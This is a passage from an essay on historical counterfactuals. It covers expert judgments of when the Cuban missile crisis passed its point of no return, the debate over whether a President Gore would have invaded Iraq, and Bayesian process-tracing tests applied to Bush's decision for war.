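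The archduke's future shows how quickly the changes would have accumulated. Emperor Franz Josef was 83 in the summer of 1914 and died in November 1916. If Franz Ferdinand had lived, he would probably have become emperor around the time when, on Lebow's account, the danger of war was passing. He meant to reform the structure of the empire, and he disliked the Hungarians, who had the most to lose from this. He might have started a domestic crisis that tempted Russia or Serbia to intervene, or his friendship with Kaiser Wilhelm might have helped to restrain Germany. If the archduke's car had driven on, it is fairly safe to say that there would have been no war over his murder in August 1914, but any claim about 1917 has to account for his probable reign.

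## The Cuban missile crisis: experts date the point of no return

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy saw U-2 spy plane photographs of missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. His advisers told him that once the sites were working, the Soviet Union could launch a nuclear strike on the American mainland almost without warning. As Michigan Public (2022) recounts, Kennedy and his advisers settled on a naval blockade, or "quarantine", to make the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October. In return, the United States assured him that it would not invade Cuba and promised to remove its own missiles from Turkey, a promise that stayed secret for the next quarter of a century.

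Historians still disagree widely about how close war came. The American Scholar puts two recent books at opposite ends of the debate, Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* and Theodore Voorhees's *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers*. Voorhees thinks there was never much danger of a nuclear war. Martin Sherwin's history of the crisis attributes its peaceful end to what Ambinder calls "dumb luck" in *Saved By Accident*.

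Some of this is a dispute about evidence. In the best-known near miss, a Soviet submarine captain named Savitsky was about to use a nuclear torpedo until Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine detachment, stopped him. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* points out that the story rests on contradictory oral history, and agrees with a historian who called the chance of nuclear war from that incident "exceedingly small". But the total risk also depends on other possible routes to war. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted him to bomb the missile sites, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *13 days — and what was learned* (2012) reports that Fidel Castro's letter of 27 October urged Khrushchev to destroy America in a nuclear first strike. Estimating the combined risk takes judgement, and in 2001 two scholars published an attempt to measure how experts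 make that judgement.

### The counterfactuals that drove the crisis

According to Lebow, Kennedy himself relied on a counterfactual. He thought Khrushchev had sent the missiles because he doubted American resolve, and would not have sent them if Kennedy had stood firmer in 1961, over Berlin or at the Bay of Pigs, where a landing by American-backed Cuban exiles had failed. Kennedy concluded that he had to force the missiles out or face a more serious challenge in Berlin later. Officials and many scholars kept repeating the claim after the crisis, and Lebow thinks it helped lead the United States into Vietnam.

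Soviet evidence that came to light under Mikhail Gorbachev suggested instead that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve. He expected an invasion of Cuba and sent the missiles secretly because he feared that the American navy would otherwise stop the ships. The journalist Michael Dobbs, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says the Bay of Pigs and Operation Mongoose, the covert American campaign against Castro, convinced Khrushchev that Kennedy meant to invade. Kennedy had no such intention and did not see how his actions looked from Moscow. If this is right, Khrushchev might have sent the missiles sooner had Kennedy been tougher.

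The archives could correct this belief because it depended on a fact about Khrushchev's mind in 1962. But after several years in the archives of four countries and interviews with former officials, Lebow and the political scientist Janice Gross Stein still had no hard evidence of the motives behind some of the main decisions. They suspect that Khrushchev himself was never clear about how much each of his aims mattered. So even in a case that Lebow calls rich in evidence, anyone judging what Khrushchev would have done after an air strike has to rely on general beliefs about how leaders and states behave.

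### Three ways to reject a counterfactual

Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), studied how belief in covering laws affects historical judgement. A covering law is a general rule used to explain particular events, such as the rule that states with nuclear weapons do not fight each other. Someone who uses that rule to explain why the crisis ended peacefully is unlikely to welcome the suggestion that it nearly ended in war. Tetlock and Lebow surveyed 87 scholars in one study and 63 in another, and compared each scholar's theories with their reasons for rejecting particular counterfactuals.

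They distinguished three defences. Suppose someone claims that a US air strike on the missile sites would have led to nuclear war. A believer in nuclear deterrence can reply that Kennedy was never going to order the strike. Or she can grant the strike but argue that Khrushchev would have accepted the loss rather than risk Moscow. Or she can grant that fighting would have followed but argue that a ceasefire would soon have ended it and the Cold War would have gone on much as before. This last defence relies on a redirecting counterfactual, in which history returns to its course after a disruption.

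Scholars use the same defences in conversation. In *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* (2009), Lebow describes how colleagues responded at his seminars. When he said that the missile crisis could have led to a superpower war, they denied the link, replying that policymakers are not entirely irrational and that the Soviet Union, outgunned in the Caribbean and in nuclear weapons, had no choice but to give way. Kennedy's military adviser Maxwell Taylor had argued much the same during the crisis, adding that more sober Soviet officials would take over if Khrushchev refused to back down. When Lebow suggested that the First World War might not have happened if Franz Ferdinand had lived, colleagues told him that something else would have started it, which is the defence that history returns to its course.

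Scholars' theories correlated more strongly with denying the link and returning history to its course than with denying the antecedent. The average correlation was 0.54 for the first two and 0.29 for the third, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that about 29 percent of the variation between scholars is associated with their theories in the first two cases, and about 8 percent in the third.

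The difference makes sense because a theory of deterrence helps predict how Khrushchev would have answered an air strike, but is of little help in judging whether Kennedy might have had a bad night and ordered one. In the debate over July 1914, Levy and Lebow likewise agree that the assassination could easily have failed but disagree about what Germany would have done in the following years. Expert agreement that things could have started differently is therefore better evidence about whether an outcome was avoidable than agreement about where they would have led, at least if the experts all share a theory.

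A correlation between scholars' theories and their views of the missile crisis doesn't prove prejudice, however. People use theories to work out what would follow from what, so a scholar's view of deterrence should affect her view of the crisis. But her reasoning becomes circular if she also counts the crisis as evidence for the theory. Lebow thinks analysts did this throughout the Cold War, taking counterfactuals from deterrence theory and then using them to confirm it. When the Soviet Union did not attack Berlin, they assumed that it would have done so without American threats, and counted this as a success for deterrence. When it put missiles in Cuba, they said that firmer threats would have prevented it.

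### Drawing the curves

Tetlock and Lebow also asked experts to estimate probabilities for the missile crisis. To draw an inevitability curve, an expert works backwards day by day from the end of the crisis, marking how likely some form of peaceful ending was on each date. The curve must finish at 1, because a peaceful outcome was certain by then. It stays near 1 throughout for an expert who thinks there was never any danger, and starts much lower for one who agrees with Sherwin. To draw an impossibility curve, the expert does the same for all the more violent endings taken together. This curve must finish at 0, because those endings had become impossible.

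Let p(t) be the probability that an expert gives to a peaceful ending as things stood on date t, and q(t) the probability of a more violent one. The crisis had to end in one way or the other, so on every date

p(t) + q(t) = 1

The probability of peace (p) and the probability of war (q) on any day must add up to 1, so each curve should be the other turned upside down, and it should make no difference which one an expert draws. The point of no return is the date on which p reaches 1, or a chosen threshold close to 1. On the same date, q should reach 0, or come equally close to it.

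An inevitability curve shows how likely the outcome was given what everyone was likely to do. Unlike the measure of avoidability defined at the start, it doesn't consider what a particular actor could have done. If the keeper of the dam was certain to leave the spillway shut at noon, the curve puts the probability of a flood at 0.6, although he could have cut it to 0.1 by opening the spillway. A curve can even reach 1 while someone could still prevent the outcome but nobody expects him to, which is roughly how Schroeder saw Europe in 1914.

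The last date on the axis also matters, because the experts must give the outcome a probability of 1 there. Tetlock and Lebow's curves stop at the end of October. New Kontinent's *The Real Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* dates the end of the crisis to 20 November, when the Soviet Union agreed to remove bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. In mid-November Kennedy's committee was still discussing what to do if the Cubans shot down an American plane, since Castro had renewed his orders to fire. If the crisis ended in November, a curve that reaches 1 in October does so too early.

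### Asking about peace and asking about war

In their first experiment, Tetlock and Lebow compared the judgments of 76 experts, some of whom had estimated the chance of peace and the others the chance of war. The two sets of probabilities should have summed to 1, but they summed to 1.19.

If the judged probabilities of peace (p) and war (q) sum to 1.19, then q exceeds 1 − p by 0.19. Asking experts how likely peace was and subtracting the answer from 1 therefore gives a risk of war 19 percentage points lower than asking about war directly. The first method could put the risk at 10% and the second at 29%, even though both concern the same event and, as far as anyone knows, the experts had the same knowledge of it.

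When the same experts answered both questions, the total was only about 1.04, presumably because they noticed that one answer constrained the other. Lebow's own account of the research, published a year before the joint paper, suggests a larger effect. He wrote that the two wordings drew systematically different answers even though they stood almost side by side in the questionnaire, and that experts saw substantially more contingency when asked about alternatives. A total of 1.04 leaves little room for a difference that large. The wording seems to matter mostly for people who see only one of the questions, as nearly everyone who reads or writes history does. A historian writing about the origins of a war explains why it came, and has no reason to stop at each chapter and estimate when the last chance of peace disappeared.

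Ambiguity in the question probably accounts for some of the excess over 1. One expert could count a clash at sea that killed a dozen sailors and ended in a deal as "some form of peaceful resolution", while another could count it as a more violent ending. If the experts in each group interpreted their own category broadly, both groups would include such endings, and the total would exceed 1 without anybody being inconsistent. But these borderline endings would need a probability of about 0.19 to explain the whole excess, which seems high for one narrow kind of outcome.

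### Splitting war into six

The second experiment, with 64 experts, tested the effect of detail. Tetlock and Lebow divided the violent endings into six subsets and asked about each, distinguishing such things as whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Dividing a set of outcomes does not make any of them more likely, but the six probabilities added up to more than the experts would have given for the whole set.

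The effect was strongest among experts with a low need for closure, meaning little desire for firm answers and little dislike of open questions. When Tetlock and Lebow added up these experts' probabilities for the peaceful ending and the six violent ones, the total was 1.38 instead of 1. The experts most willing to imagine that history could have gone differently therefore gave the least coherent probabilities. Experts who like definite answers resisted the scenarios, which kept their probabilities more coherent.

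Psychologists had already found the same effect in judgments about other topics. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994 that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that a description seems more probable the more support it brings to mind. "War" brings to mind one vague picture, while six specific descriptions, such as "a conventional war confined to the Caribbean" and "a nuclear exchange in Europe", bring to mind six, each with its own reasons why it might have happened. In the original version of the theory, the probabilities people give to two complementary descriptions still sum to 1, so the theory explains the effect of splitting but not the sum of 1.19 in the first experiment.

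Another possible cause is that few people are comfortable writing 0.01 on a questionnaire. If an expert assigns at least 0.05 to anything she thinks possible, her estimates for six possible subsets will add up to a risk of war of at least 0.30, whatever else she believes about the crisis.

Splitting also weakened the correlation between experts' theories and their judgments of the crisis from 0.61 to 0.27, which means the share of variation explained fell from about 37 percent to about 7. Apparently experts rely on their theories when they give one number for the risk of war, but rely more on the details of the story when they have to think through a blockade that goes wrong or a strike that kills Soviet soldiers. Each correlation is based on at most 64 people, so the true value of the lower one could easily be 0.05 or 0.45, and the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

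### When did the West's dominance become inevitable?

A crisis of two weeks has an obvious beginning and end. For their third experiment Tetlock and Lebow turned to the rise of the West and asked 63 experts for two dates, when Western dominance of the world became inevitable and when every alternative to it became impossible. Some of the judgments followed a question about the alternatives as a whole, and others came after the experts had considered them split into kinds. The average dates were these:

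| How the experts considered the alternatives | Western dominance inevitable | All alternatives impossible |
|---|---|---|
| As a whole | 1731 | 1749 |
| Split into kinds | 1751 | 1787 |

The two dates in each row should match, because an outcome is inevitable exactly when no other outcome is possible. Instead there was an 18-year gap in which the average expert considered Western dominance certain but another outcome still possible. Splitting the alternatives doubled the gap to 36 years and moved both dates later.

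The earliest and latest dates are 56 years apart, enough to change how a historian judges particular events. In 1757 the East India Company won the battle of Plassey, which gave it control of Bengal. If alternatives to Western dominance had become impossible by 1749, the battle could have affected only how the West came to dominate, not whether it did. If they remained possible until 1787, a different result at Plassey might have mattered a good deal. A historian's judgment of the battle could therefore change with the choice of date, without any new evidence about Bengal.

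### What follows for dating a point of no return

The date an expert gives therefore depends on whether the question is about the outcome or its alternatives, how finely those alternatives are divided, and which theory the expert already held. It probably also depends on what happened in 1962, and it would be unreasonable to conclude from these experiments that the danger was no greater on 16 October than in the middle of the following year. But a claim such as "by the 27th the worst was over" depends a good deal on its author's method as well as on the events.

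A historian working alone could apply the same questions to July 1914. She can ask when general war became inevitable and, separately, when every peaceful settlement became impossible. If she answers as Tetlock and Lebow's experts did, her second date will be later than her first. It will move later again if she considers the settlements one at a time (the Halt in Belgrade plan, an early British warning, a conference of the powers). The interval between her earliest and latest dates is a fair measure of how much she doesn't know, and reporting it is more honest than choosing a single date within it.

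Whether to use the earlier or later date depends on the purpose. People trying to prevent an outcome do more harm by giving up too early than by trying too long, so they have reason to use the later date and to list the ways out in as much detail as they can. Anyone judging whether a statesman deserves blame should be more careful with the later date, because the experts reached it by imagining ways out that he may have had no reason to believe in.

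### A cure for determinism, or a source of incoherence

Tetlock and Lebow allow two readings of the splitting effect. The first is that splitting corrects hindsight bias. People who know how events ended raise their estimate of how likely that ending was, and thinking in detail about the alternatives brings back possibilities they had stopped considering. The second is that splitting creates a bias of its own, because it leads people to assign probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent.

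Lebow later used experiments and surveys in *Forbidden Fruit* to explain why policymakers and scholars resist the idea that great events were contingent. In an article about the book, Lebow (2010) writes that their attachment to inevitability reaches the point of "obvious absurdity". In his 2009 article, he also points to career incentives. Historians and social scientists make their names by proposing new causes for famous events, but hardly anyone manages to eliminate an old cause, so the causes accumulate until the event looks inevitable.

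Lebow's most telling evidence comes from interviews that he and Richard Herrmann held with American, Soviet and European officials who had taken part in ending the Cold War. Almost all of them believed that it had to end when and how it did. Yet they also insisted that the steps they had worked on, such as arms control or the unification of Germany, could easily have failed without their own skill and their good relations with the other side. When pressed, they struggled to reconcile these beliefs. The experts had likewise seen more ways the crisis could have led to war when they considered it in pieces, but a confusing questionnaire can't explain the officials' inconsistency, because they weren't given one.

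Lebow also argues that if these outcomes had been so determined, the conditions behind them should have been visible at the time, yet hardly anyone predicted the start of the Cold War or its end. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an outcome can be settled long before it happens without people knowing enough to predict it. A bridge with a hidden crack may be certain to fall next winter even though every engineer expects it to stand.

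The main difficulty with this cure is that Tetlock and Lebow split only the violent endings into separate scenarios. Peaceful endings can be split too. Khrushchev might have turned his ships round and withdrawn the missiles for nothing, the two sides might have publicly traded the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, or the missiles might have stayed in Cuba under inspection. If experts had judged these separately and the violent endings as a block, the same habit of mind should have raised the total probability they gave to peace.

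In an invented example, an expert gives peace a probability of 0.8 and war 0.2. When war is split into six outcomes, she gives them probabilities that total 0.58, so peace and war now sum to 1.38. Dividing by that total to make the probabilities coherent again puts peace at 0.58 and war at 0.42. If peace had been split instead, and she had given its outcomes a total of 1.1 with war still at 0.2, the same correction would have put peace at about 0.85. Rescaling makes the probabilities sum to 1, but the result still depends on which side was split. If splitting corrects hindsight bias, some of the added contingency should remain when experts split both sides equally finely, and that experiment would be worth running.

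Until someone does, it is probably sensible to assume that the two readings describe the same mechanism at different doses. An expert who has never considered how a war might have started in October 1962 is likely to learn something from considering two or three ways, but by the sixth he may only be responding to the form.

### Who answered, and how anyone could check

Between 26 and 31 percent of the experts whom Tetlock and Lebow approached replied. At those rates, recruiting the 76 people in the first experiment would have taken some 250 to 290 invitations. Scholars who don't take counterfactuals seriously were presumably less likely to complete a questionnaire full of them, so those who answered may have been more open to contingency than their profession. This makes figures such as 1731 a poor guide to what historians in general think. Comparisons between different versions of a question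 are less affected, because they depend on how similar people responded to different wordings.

There seems to be no independent replication with new experts and a different crisis, which would be useful because the study's samples are so small. Most later discussion concerns Tetlock's broader work on experts, especially *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which found that open-minded forecasters do better than those who apply one big idea to everything. *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, a post on the economics blog Bet On It, argues that short-range counterfactuals are still worthwhile. If nobody had murdered Julius Caesar in 44 BC, he would very likely have led Rome for another five or ten years, and the civil war that followed his death would not have happened, but we can't tell whether the empire would have lasted longer. This fits the rule about keeping the consequent close in time.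 However, a short range is not enough by itself, since the missile crisis lasted less than two weeks by the usual dating and the choice of question still moved estimates of the risk of war by 19 points.

A more promising check is what Gill, Trachtenberg, Tetlock and colleagues call retrodiction in *Predicting the Past* (2025). Before seeing the documents, a historian states what they will show, how confident she is and why, and others compare her prediction with the documents when they appear. She could put the prediction in an article or register it before going to the archive. The political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth did something similar when they published specific predictions about what Soviet records would reveal about Moscow's retreat at the end of the Cold War.

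Gill and colleagues also propose tournaments in which experts predict the contents of newly released papers that the organisers have already read. These would be modelled on the forecasting tournaments of the 1980s and 1990s, which collected nearly 30,000 forecasts and scored them for accuracy. Rival scholars could agree beforehand on which documents would count against each side's view, and recording predictions in advance would leave less room for hindsight. Some predictions can never be tested, because the relevant papers burned or nobody wrote anything down.

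For the missile crisis, this would mean asking Voorhees and Plokhy to predict what the next Soviet file will show, perhaps about the orders officers in Cuba had in case of an American landing. Accurate predictions would show readers whose connecting principles to trust, just as the Gorbachev-era evidence discredited Kennedy's theory of why the missiles came. But the curves themselves could be scored only in a world that somebody can run more than once, since no archive records a war that didn't happen.

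## Iraq 2003: a different president and the evidence in the records

On 20 March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to overthrow its dictator, Saddam Hussein. President George W. Bush had argued that Saddam was hiding chemical and biological weapons, was working on nuclear ones and might give them to terrorists. Baghdad fell within three weeks, but the invaders found no stockpiles, and by the summer they faced an insurgency. Iraq had played no part in the attacks of 11 September 2001, and no alliance or mobilisation timetable forced Bush to act. Many people therefore believe that a different president would not have invaded.

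Bush won the 2000 election by carrying Florida by 537 votes. Levy treats a victory for his opponent, Vice-President Al Gore, as a good example of a minimal rewrite. It requires only that a few more ballots with "hanging chads", scraps of card not fully punched out, count for Gore. Iraq, the American army and al-Qaeda's plans can all stay as they were.

Even if Gore could easily have won, that isn't evidence of what he would have done about Iraq, which Levy calls a separate and more difficult question. Gore would also have had different advisers and a different relationship with Congress, and a cotenable account of his presidency has to allow for those changes. People who are sure he would have avoided war usually rely on a theory about why Bush invaded.

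### The case that Gore would also have invaded

The most popular theory of the invasion blames Bush and a group of officials known as neoconservatives, who wanted to use American power to remove hostile dictators and spread democracy. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) quotes Joe Biden, then a senator who had voted to authorise the war, complaining in July 2003 that the neoconservatives had "captured the heart and mind of the President".

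In his 2012 book *Explaining the Iraq War*, the Canadian political scientist Frank Harvey attacks the theory that the war required neoconservatives in power, which he calls "neoconism". The theory implies that a Gore presidency would have been enough to prevent the war, and Harvey thinks its supporters have never tested this implication. Elman, Ferguson and Mueller (2017), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"*, describe his method as a comparison of three worlds: the actual world, in which Bush is president and there is a war; one in which Gore is president and there is peace; and one in which Gore is president and there is still a war. Most people compare the actual world only with the peaceful Gore world. Harvey asks which of the two Gore worlds fits the evidence better, and concludes that it is the one with the war.

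Dawisha (2013) sets out Harvey's evidence in a favourable review, *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*. Harvey begins with Gore's beliefs. In April 2000 Gore said there could be no comprehensive peace while Saddam stayed in power and that American policy was to see him gone. In a February 2002 speech he said the United States should face global challenges with others if possible and "alone if we must". Harvey also collected speeches and articles by the people likely to have advised Gore, who also saw Saddam as a menace and his removal as a legitimate aim.

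Congress would probably not have restrained Gore. Harvey expects that senators would have given him the same authority to use force that they gave Bush in October 2002. Dawisha agrees, arguing that Democrats overwhelmingly backed the resolution, but this overstates their support. Senate Democrats voted for it 29 to 21, and most House Democrats voted against it. Some of those opponents might have supported a president of their own party, so the vote is still some evidence for Harvey's view, but Gore would have led a divided party.

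Gore would also have received much the same intelligence. Critics of Bush concentrate on the false claims that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, and had tried to buy uranium in Africa. Harvey replies that these were a small part of hundreds of American, British, UN and European estimates, almost all seriously flawed. UN weapons inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, Western agencies had few informants there, and much of their information was years old. As late as 6 March 2003, Hans Blix, the head of the inspectors, presented a report with 175 pages of unresolved disarmament issues.

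Saddam caused much of the confusion. Harvey concludes from interviews with him in prison that he wanted Iran and Israel to believe he might still have the weapons. He destroyed the weapons and the records of their destruction, and he stopped Iraqi scientists from going abroad, where they could have spoken freely. Officials in Washington took the travel ban as a sign that he had something to hide. Saddam also doubted that the Americans would fight a ground war, and he told his advisers to leave interpreting American policy to him because America was his "specialty". He would probably have made the same mistakes with Gore in the White House.

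Harvey's article *President Al Gore and the 2003 Iraq War* (2012) explains the war by path dependence and momentum, with each step making the next harder to avoid. In this account, any president after September 2001 would have wanted the inspectors back. Saddam would not readmit them without a credible threat, which required a vote in Congress, a UN resolution and troops near Iraq. When he still failed to cooperate fully, the president would have had to attack or back down publicly.

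### What the critics say

Richard Ned Lebow admitted that he scoffed at the idea that Gore would have gone to war with Iraq until he read Harvey's book, which he then reviewed. In the review, he asked whether Gore would have used the September 11 attacks as Bush did, or might have pursued al-Qaeda differently and left Iraq alone. Harvey (2012) answers Lebow's criticisms one by one in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*. Harvey thinks more success in Afghanistan would only have freed Gore to turn to Iraq sooner, and that Republicans would have blamed the Clinton–Gore administration for the loss of weapons inspections in Iraq in 1998.

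Lebow also warned against taking politicians' statements at face value. Harvey replies that he doesn't rely on statements alone, but that a great many support his view and practically none suggest that Gore would have avoided war. That goes too far, because Gore said in San Francisco in September 2002 that Bush's course on Iraq could seriously damage the campaign against terrorism. Gore did accept that Saddam was a threat, and he objected mainly to the timing and to acting without allies.

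Another problem with the hawkish statements is that people who talked this way about Saddam had already held power and chosen something well short of war. The Clinton–Gore administration called for his removal, which Congress made official policy in the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998. That December the administration bombed Iraq for four days but did not invade. September 2001 may have changed these people's minds, as it seems to have changed Bush's, but statements made before then are weak evidence that it did.

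Lebow and Harvey disagree most clearly about public opinion. Lebow thinks Americans worried about Iraq because the administration kept telling them to. Harvey points out that support for Bush rose sharply once he adopted the strategy that Gore and most Democrats favoured, which was to go to Congress and the UN. But people who approved of that strategy may have wanted inspections backed by a threat, and could also have supported a president who stopped there.

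Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist who studies how presidents' beliefs shape the wars they fight, raises a different objection. Saunders (2013) argues that someone who expects a long and difficult reconstruction is less likely to start the war. Bush disliked nation-building and expected a quick war with little rebuilding, while Gore had spoken repeatedly of the need to rebuild Iraq. In a comment on a post by Nexon, another political scientist who doubts that Gore would have invaded, she adds that Democrats who supported Bush after he put Iraq on the agenda might never have put it there themselves. Gore could also have argued for keeping the inspectors in Iraq, and voters often forgive a leader who backs down and explains why.

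Harvey may also have tested too weak a version of the leadership theory. Stieb cites several scholars who agree that neoconservatives were not decisive but still assign a large role to Bush, Vice-President Dick Cheney and Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay call these men "assertive nationalists", who were ready to use force against threats but not eager to remake other countries. Showing that the war did not depend on the neoconservatives does not refute this version of the theory. Lebow made a similar criticism, and Harvey replied that his evidence is broad enough to deal with the alternatives.

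Harvey's path to a Gore war has about five steps: Gore confronts Iraq, he gets his resolutions, Saddam falls short, Gore decides that inspections have failed, and he orders a full invasion. As a rough calculation, if each step has a probability of 0.85 given the ones before it, the whole path has a probability of 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44. For three-to-one odds of war, each step would need a probability of about 0.94. Harvey's idea of momentum is a reason to think the later steps would have been that likely, and Saunders's exits are a reason to doubt it. Most of Harvey's evidence concerns the first three steps, and he makes a strong case for them, so Gore would probably have had a serious confrontation with Saddam. There is much less evidence about the last two, since Gore never had to decide whether to send an army to Baghdad.

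Nexon notes that once nearly everyone agreed the invasion had been a mistake, the claim that Gore would also have gone to war became convenient for Republicans, because it let them say Democrats would have done the same. Harvey thinks "neoconism" is just as convenient for Democrats who voted for the war. Both are probably right, but neither point is evidence of what Gore would have done.

### How process tracing works

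Historians can examine Bush's decisions through the records they left, without imagining another president. The usual method is process tracing. The researcher lists the rival explanations of an event, works out what should have happened at each step if a given explanation were true and what evidence that would have left, and then looks for that evidence.

Collier, in *Understanding Process Tracing*, stresses that good description has to come first, because nobody can analyse a sequence of events without an accurate account of each moment in it. Bennett and Checkel, in *Process Tracing*, add rules about how much detail to seek, when to start and stop, and what to do when several paths could have led to the same outcome. A researcher should also test her preferred explanation as strictly as its rivals.

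Some evidence matters much more than the rest. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests of a hypothesis, which differ in how strongly the hypothesis and its rivals each predict the evidence.

- A straw-in-the-wind test looks for evidence that is slightly more likely if the hypothesis is true, such as a quarrel between a murder suspect and the victim.
- A hoop test looks for evidence that the hypothesis has to have, as a suspect has to have been in town. Failing it nearly eliminates the hypothesis. Passing it helps only a little, since many innocent people were in town too.
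- A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the hypothesis were false, such as the murder weapon in the suspect's house. Finding it is strong support, but its absence proves little, because murderers throw weapons away.
- A doubly decisive test does the work of the hoop and the smoking gun together. Clear film of the killer's face convicts one suspect and clears the others.

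Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a belief, puts these tests on one scale. Let H be the hypothesis and E the evidence. Then

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) ÷ P(E if H is false)

The evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of its likelihoods under the two explanations, so it counts for more when it is much more likely under one than the other.

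Suppose a historian is testing the hypothesis H that a peaceful option was still open in the autumn of 2002, meaning that Bush would have called off the invasion if inspectors had satisfied him that Iraq had disarmed. She has no view either way, so she starts with odds of 1 to 1. She then finds an order telling the army to plan for bringing the troops home if the inspections succeed. She judges that the probability of such an order existing is 0.6 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false, since a government that had decided on war might still issue one for show. The odds become 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 to 1, so the probability of H is 6/7, or about 0.86.

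Now suppose that she finds no such order and applies a hoop test. If the option was live, Bush's staff should almost certainly have written something about what to do if Saddam complied. She puts the chance of such a paper at 0.95 if H is true and 0.5 if H is false. She searches all the files and finds nothing, a result with a probability of 0.05 if H is true and 0.5 if H is false. The odds of H fall to 1 to 10, and its probability to 1/11, or about 0.09.

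The next table applies the rule to all four tests, starting from even odds each time. The likelihoods are invented. The last two columns give the probability that the hypothesis is true.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if true | Chance if false | Probability after finding it | Probability after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
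| Smoking gun | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Real evidence rarely fits one of the four types exactly, and the likelihood ratio matters more than the name of the type. A researcher can use the result of one test as the starting point for the next, but only if the likelihoods in the second test take account of the first piece of evidence. For example, two officials who repeat the same rumour provide little more evidence than one.

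### When Bush decided

Bush could have stopped the war at any time until he gave the order. With him as the actor, the war's avoidability stays close to 1 until March 2003, but this measure leaves out how likely he was to stop it. Historians dispute how long he was willing to accept a peaceful ending, and other people's options depended on this. While Bush was willing, Saddam could have prevented the war by cooperating, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, might have prevented it by pressing for more time. Once Bush was no longer willing, neither of them could have done much to prevent it.

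The dates that Stieb's survey of the literature reports for Bush's decision to go to war span sixteen months. Ahsan Butt thinks Bush decided on or very soon after 11 September 2001. Michael Mazarr thinks the administration had irrevocably committed itself to Saddam's downfall by that December, though without a formal decision. John Prados dates the decision to the early spring of 2002, and Richard Haass, then head of policy planning at the State Department, dates it to that July. Melvyn Leffler thinks Bush remained undecided until January 2003.

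The main disagreement is over what Bush was doing in between. On 12 September 2002 he went to the UN and demanded that Iraq readmit the inspectors, while American troops gathered in the region. Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, called this "coercive diplomacy". Leffler sees it as a real attempt to disarm Iraq without a war. Butt and others think it was a way to win support for a war Bush had already chosen.

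Much of the evidence is straw in the wind. On 11 October 2001 Blair wrote to Bush that he had no doubt "we need to deal with Saddam" and that they could devise a strategy for later. Butt takes the letter as proof that the two men had agreed on regime change, while Leffler reads it as a rough timetable for putting pressure on Iraq. We would expect a letter like this under either account, so it hardly changes the odds. Bush's statement in his memoirs that diplomacy was his first choice hardly changes them either, because he had good reason to write it whether or not it was true.

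Haass's conversation with Rice is stronger evidence of an early decision. Pfiffner (2018) recounts in *President Bush and the Invasion of Iraq* that Haass warned Rice that war with Iraq would be a mistake, and she told him that "the president had made up his mind". If Bush was still undecided, it is hard to see why his closest foreign policy adviser would say this to a senior official. The evidence is close to conclusive, but Haass published his account in 2009, after the war had gone badly, and Rice may only have meant that Bush was determined to confront Saddam.

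The minutes of Blair's Downing Street meeting on 23 July 2002 support Haass. They record that the head of British intelligence had returned from Washington with the impression that officials there now saw military action as inevitable. The minutes were written at the time, so hindsight can't have coloured them. But they describe the mood among much the same people in the same month as Haass's account, so they add less than a second independent witness would.

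The visit to the UN suggests instead that Bush was still undecided. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, dined with him in August and warned that an invasion would leave Iraq without a government and the United States responsible for twenty-five million people. Bush then took Powell's advice to work through the UN, although Cheney and Rumsfeld thought it would be counterproductive. An undecided president would very probably have done this, but one who had already decided might have too, because Blair needed the UN effort. Mazarr also notes that Powell never challenged the wisdom of invading.

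Mazarr's best evidence is that he found almost no debate inside the administration about whether invading Iraq was a good idea. If the question was open, somebody should have argued about it in front of the president, so the hypothesis that it was open seems to fail a hoop test. But Stieb points out that scholars have seen only a fraction of the documents. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that they would know of such a debate if it took place. With the earlier figures of 0.95 and 0.5, the chance of their having found nothing is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.53 if the question was open and 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if it was closed. The ratio is 0.7, which lowers the probability that the question was open from 0.5 only to 0.41, compared with 0.09 if the files were complete. Historians of recent events should therefore be cautious about arguments from silence.

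The records can be combined using rough likelihoods, which readers may want to change. The hypothesis is again that the peaceful option was still open in the autumn of 2002.

| Evidence | If live | If not | Ratio | Probability that the option was live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.50 |
| Rice's remark to Haass | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Bush goes to the UN | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.31 |
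| No known debate on invading | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.24 |

A probability of about one in four is a reasonable summary of these three records. Someone who began with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of Leffler's account would end at a probability of about 0.49.

Stieb suggests as a compromise that Bush and his advisers were so pessimistic about Saddam's compliance that choosing coercive diplomacy was in effect a decision for war, though not quite a final one. On this view, Saddam could still have avoided war by complying, but Stieb thinks the administration set the bar so high that he was almost certain to fail.

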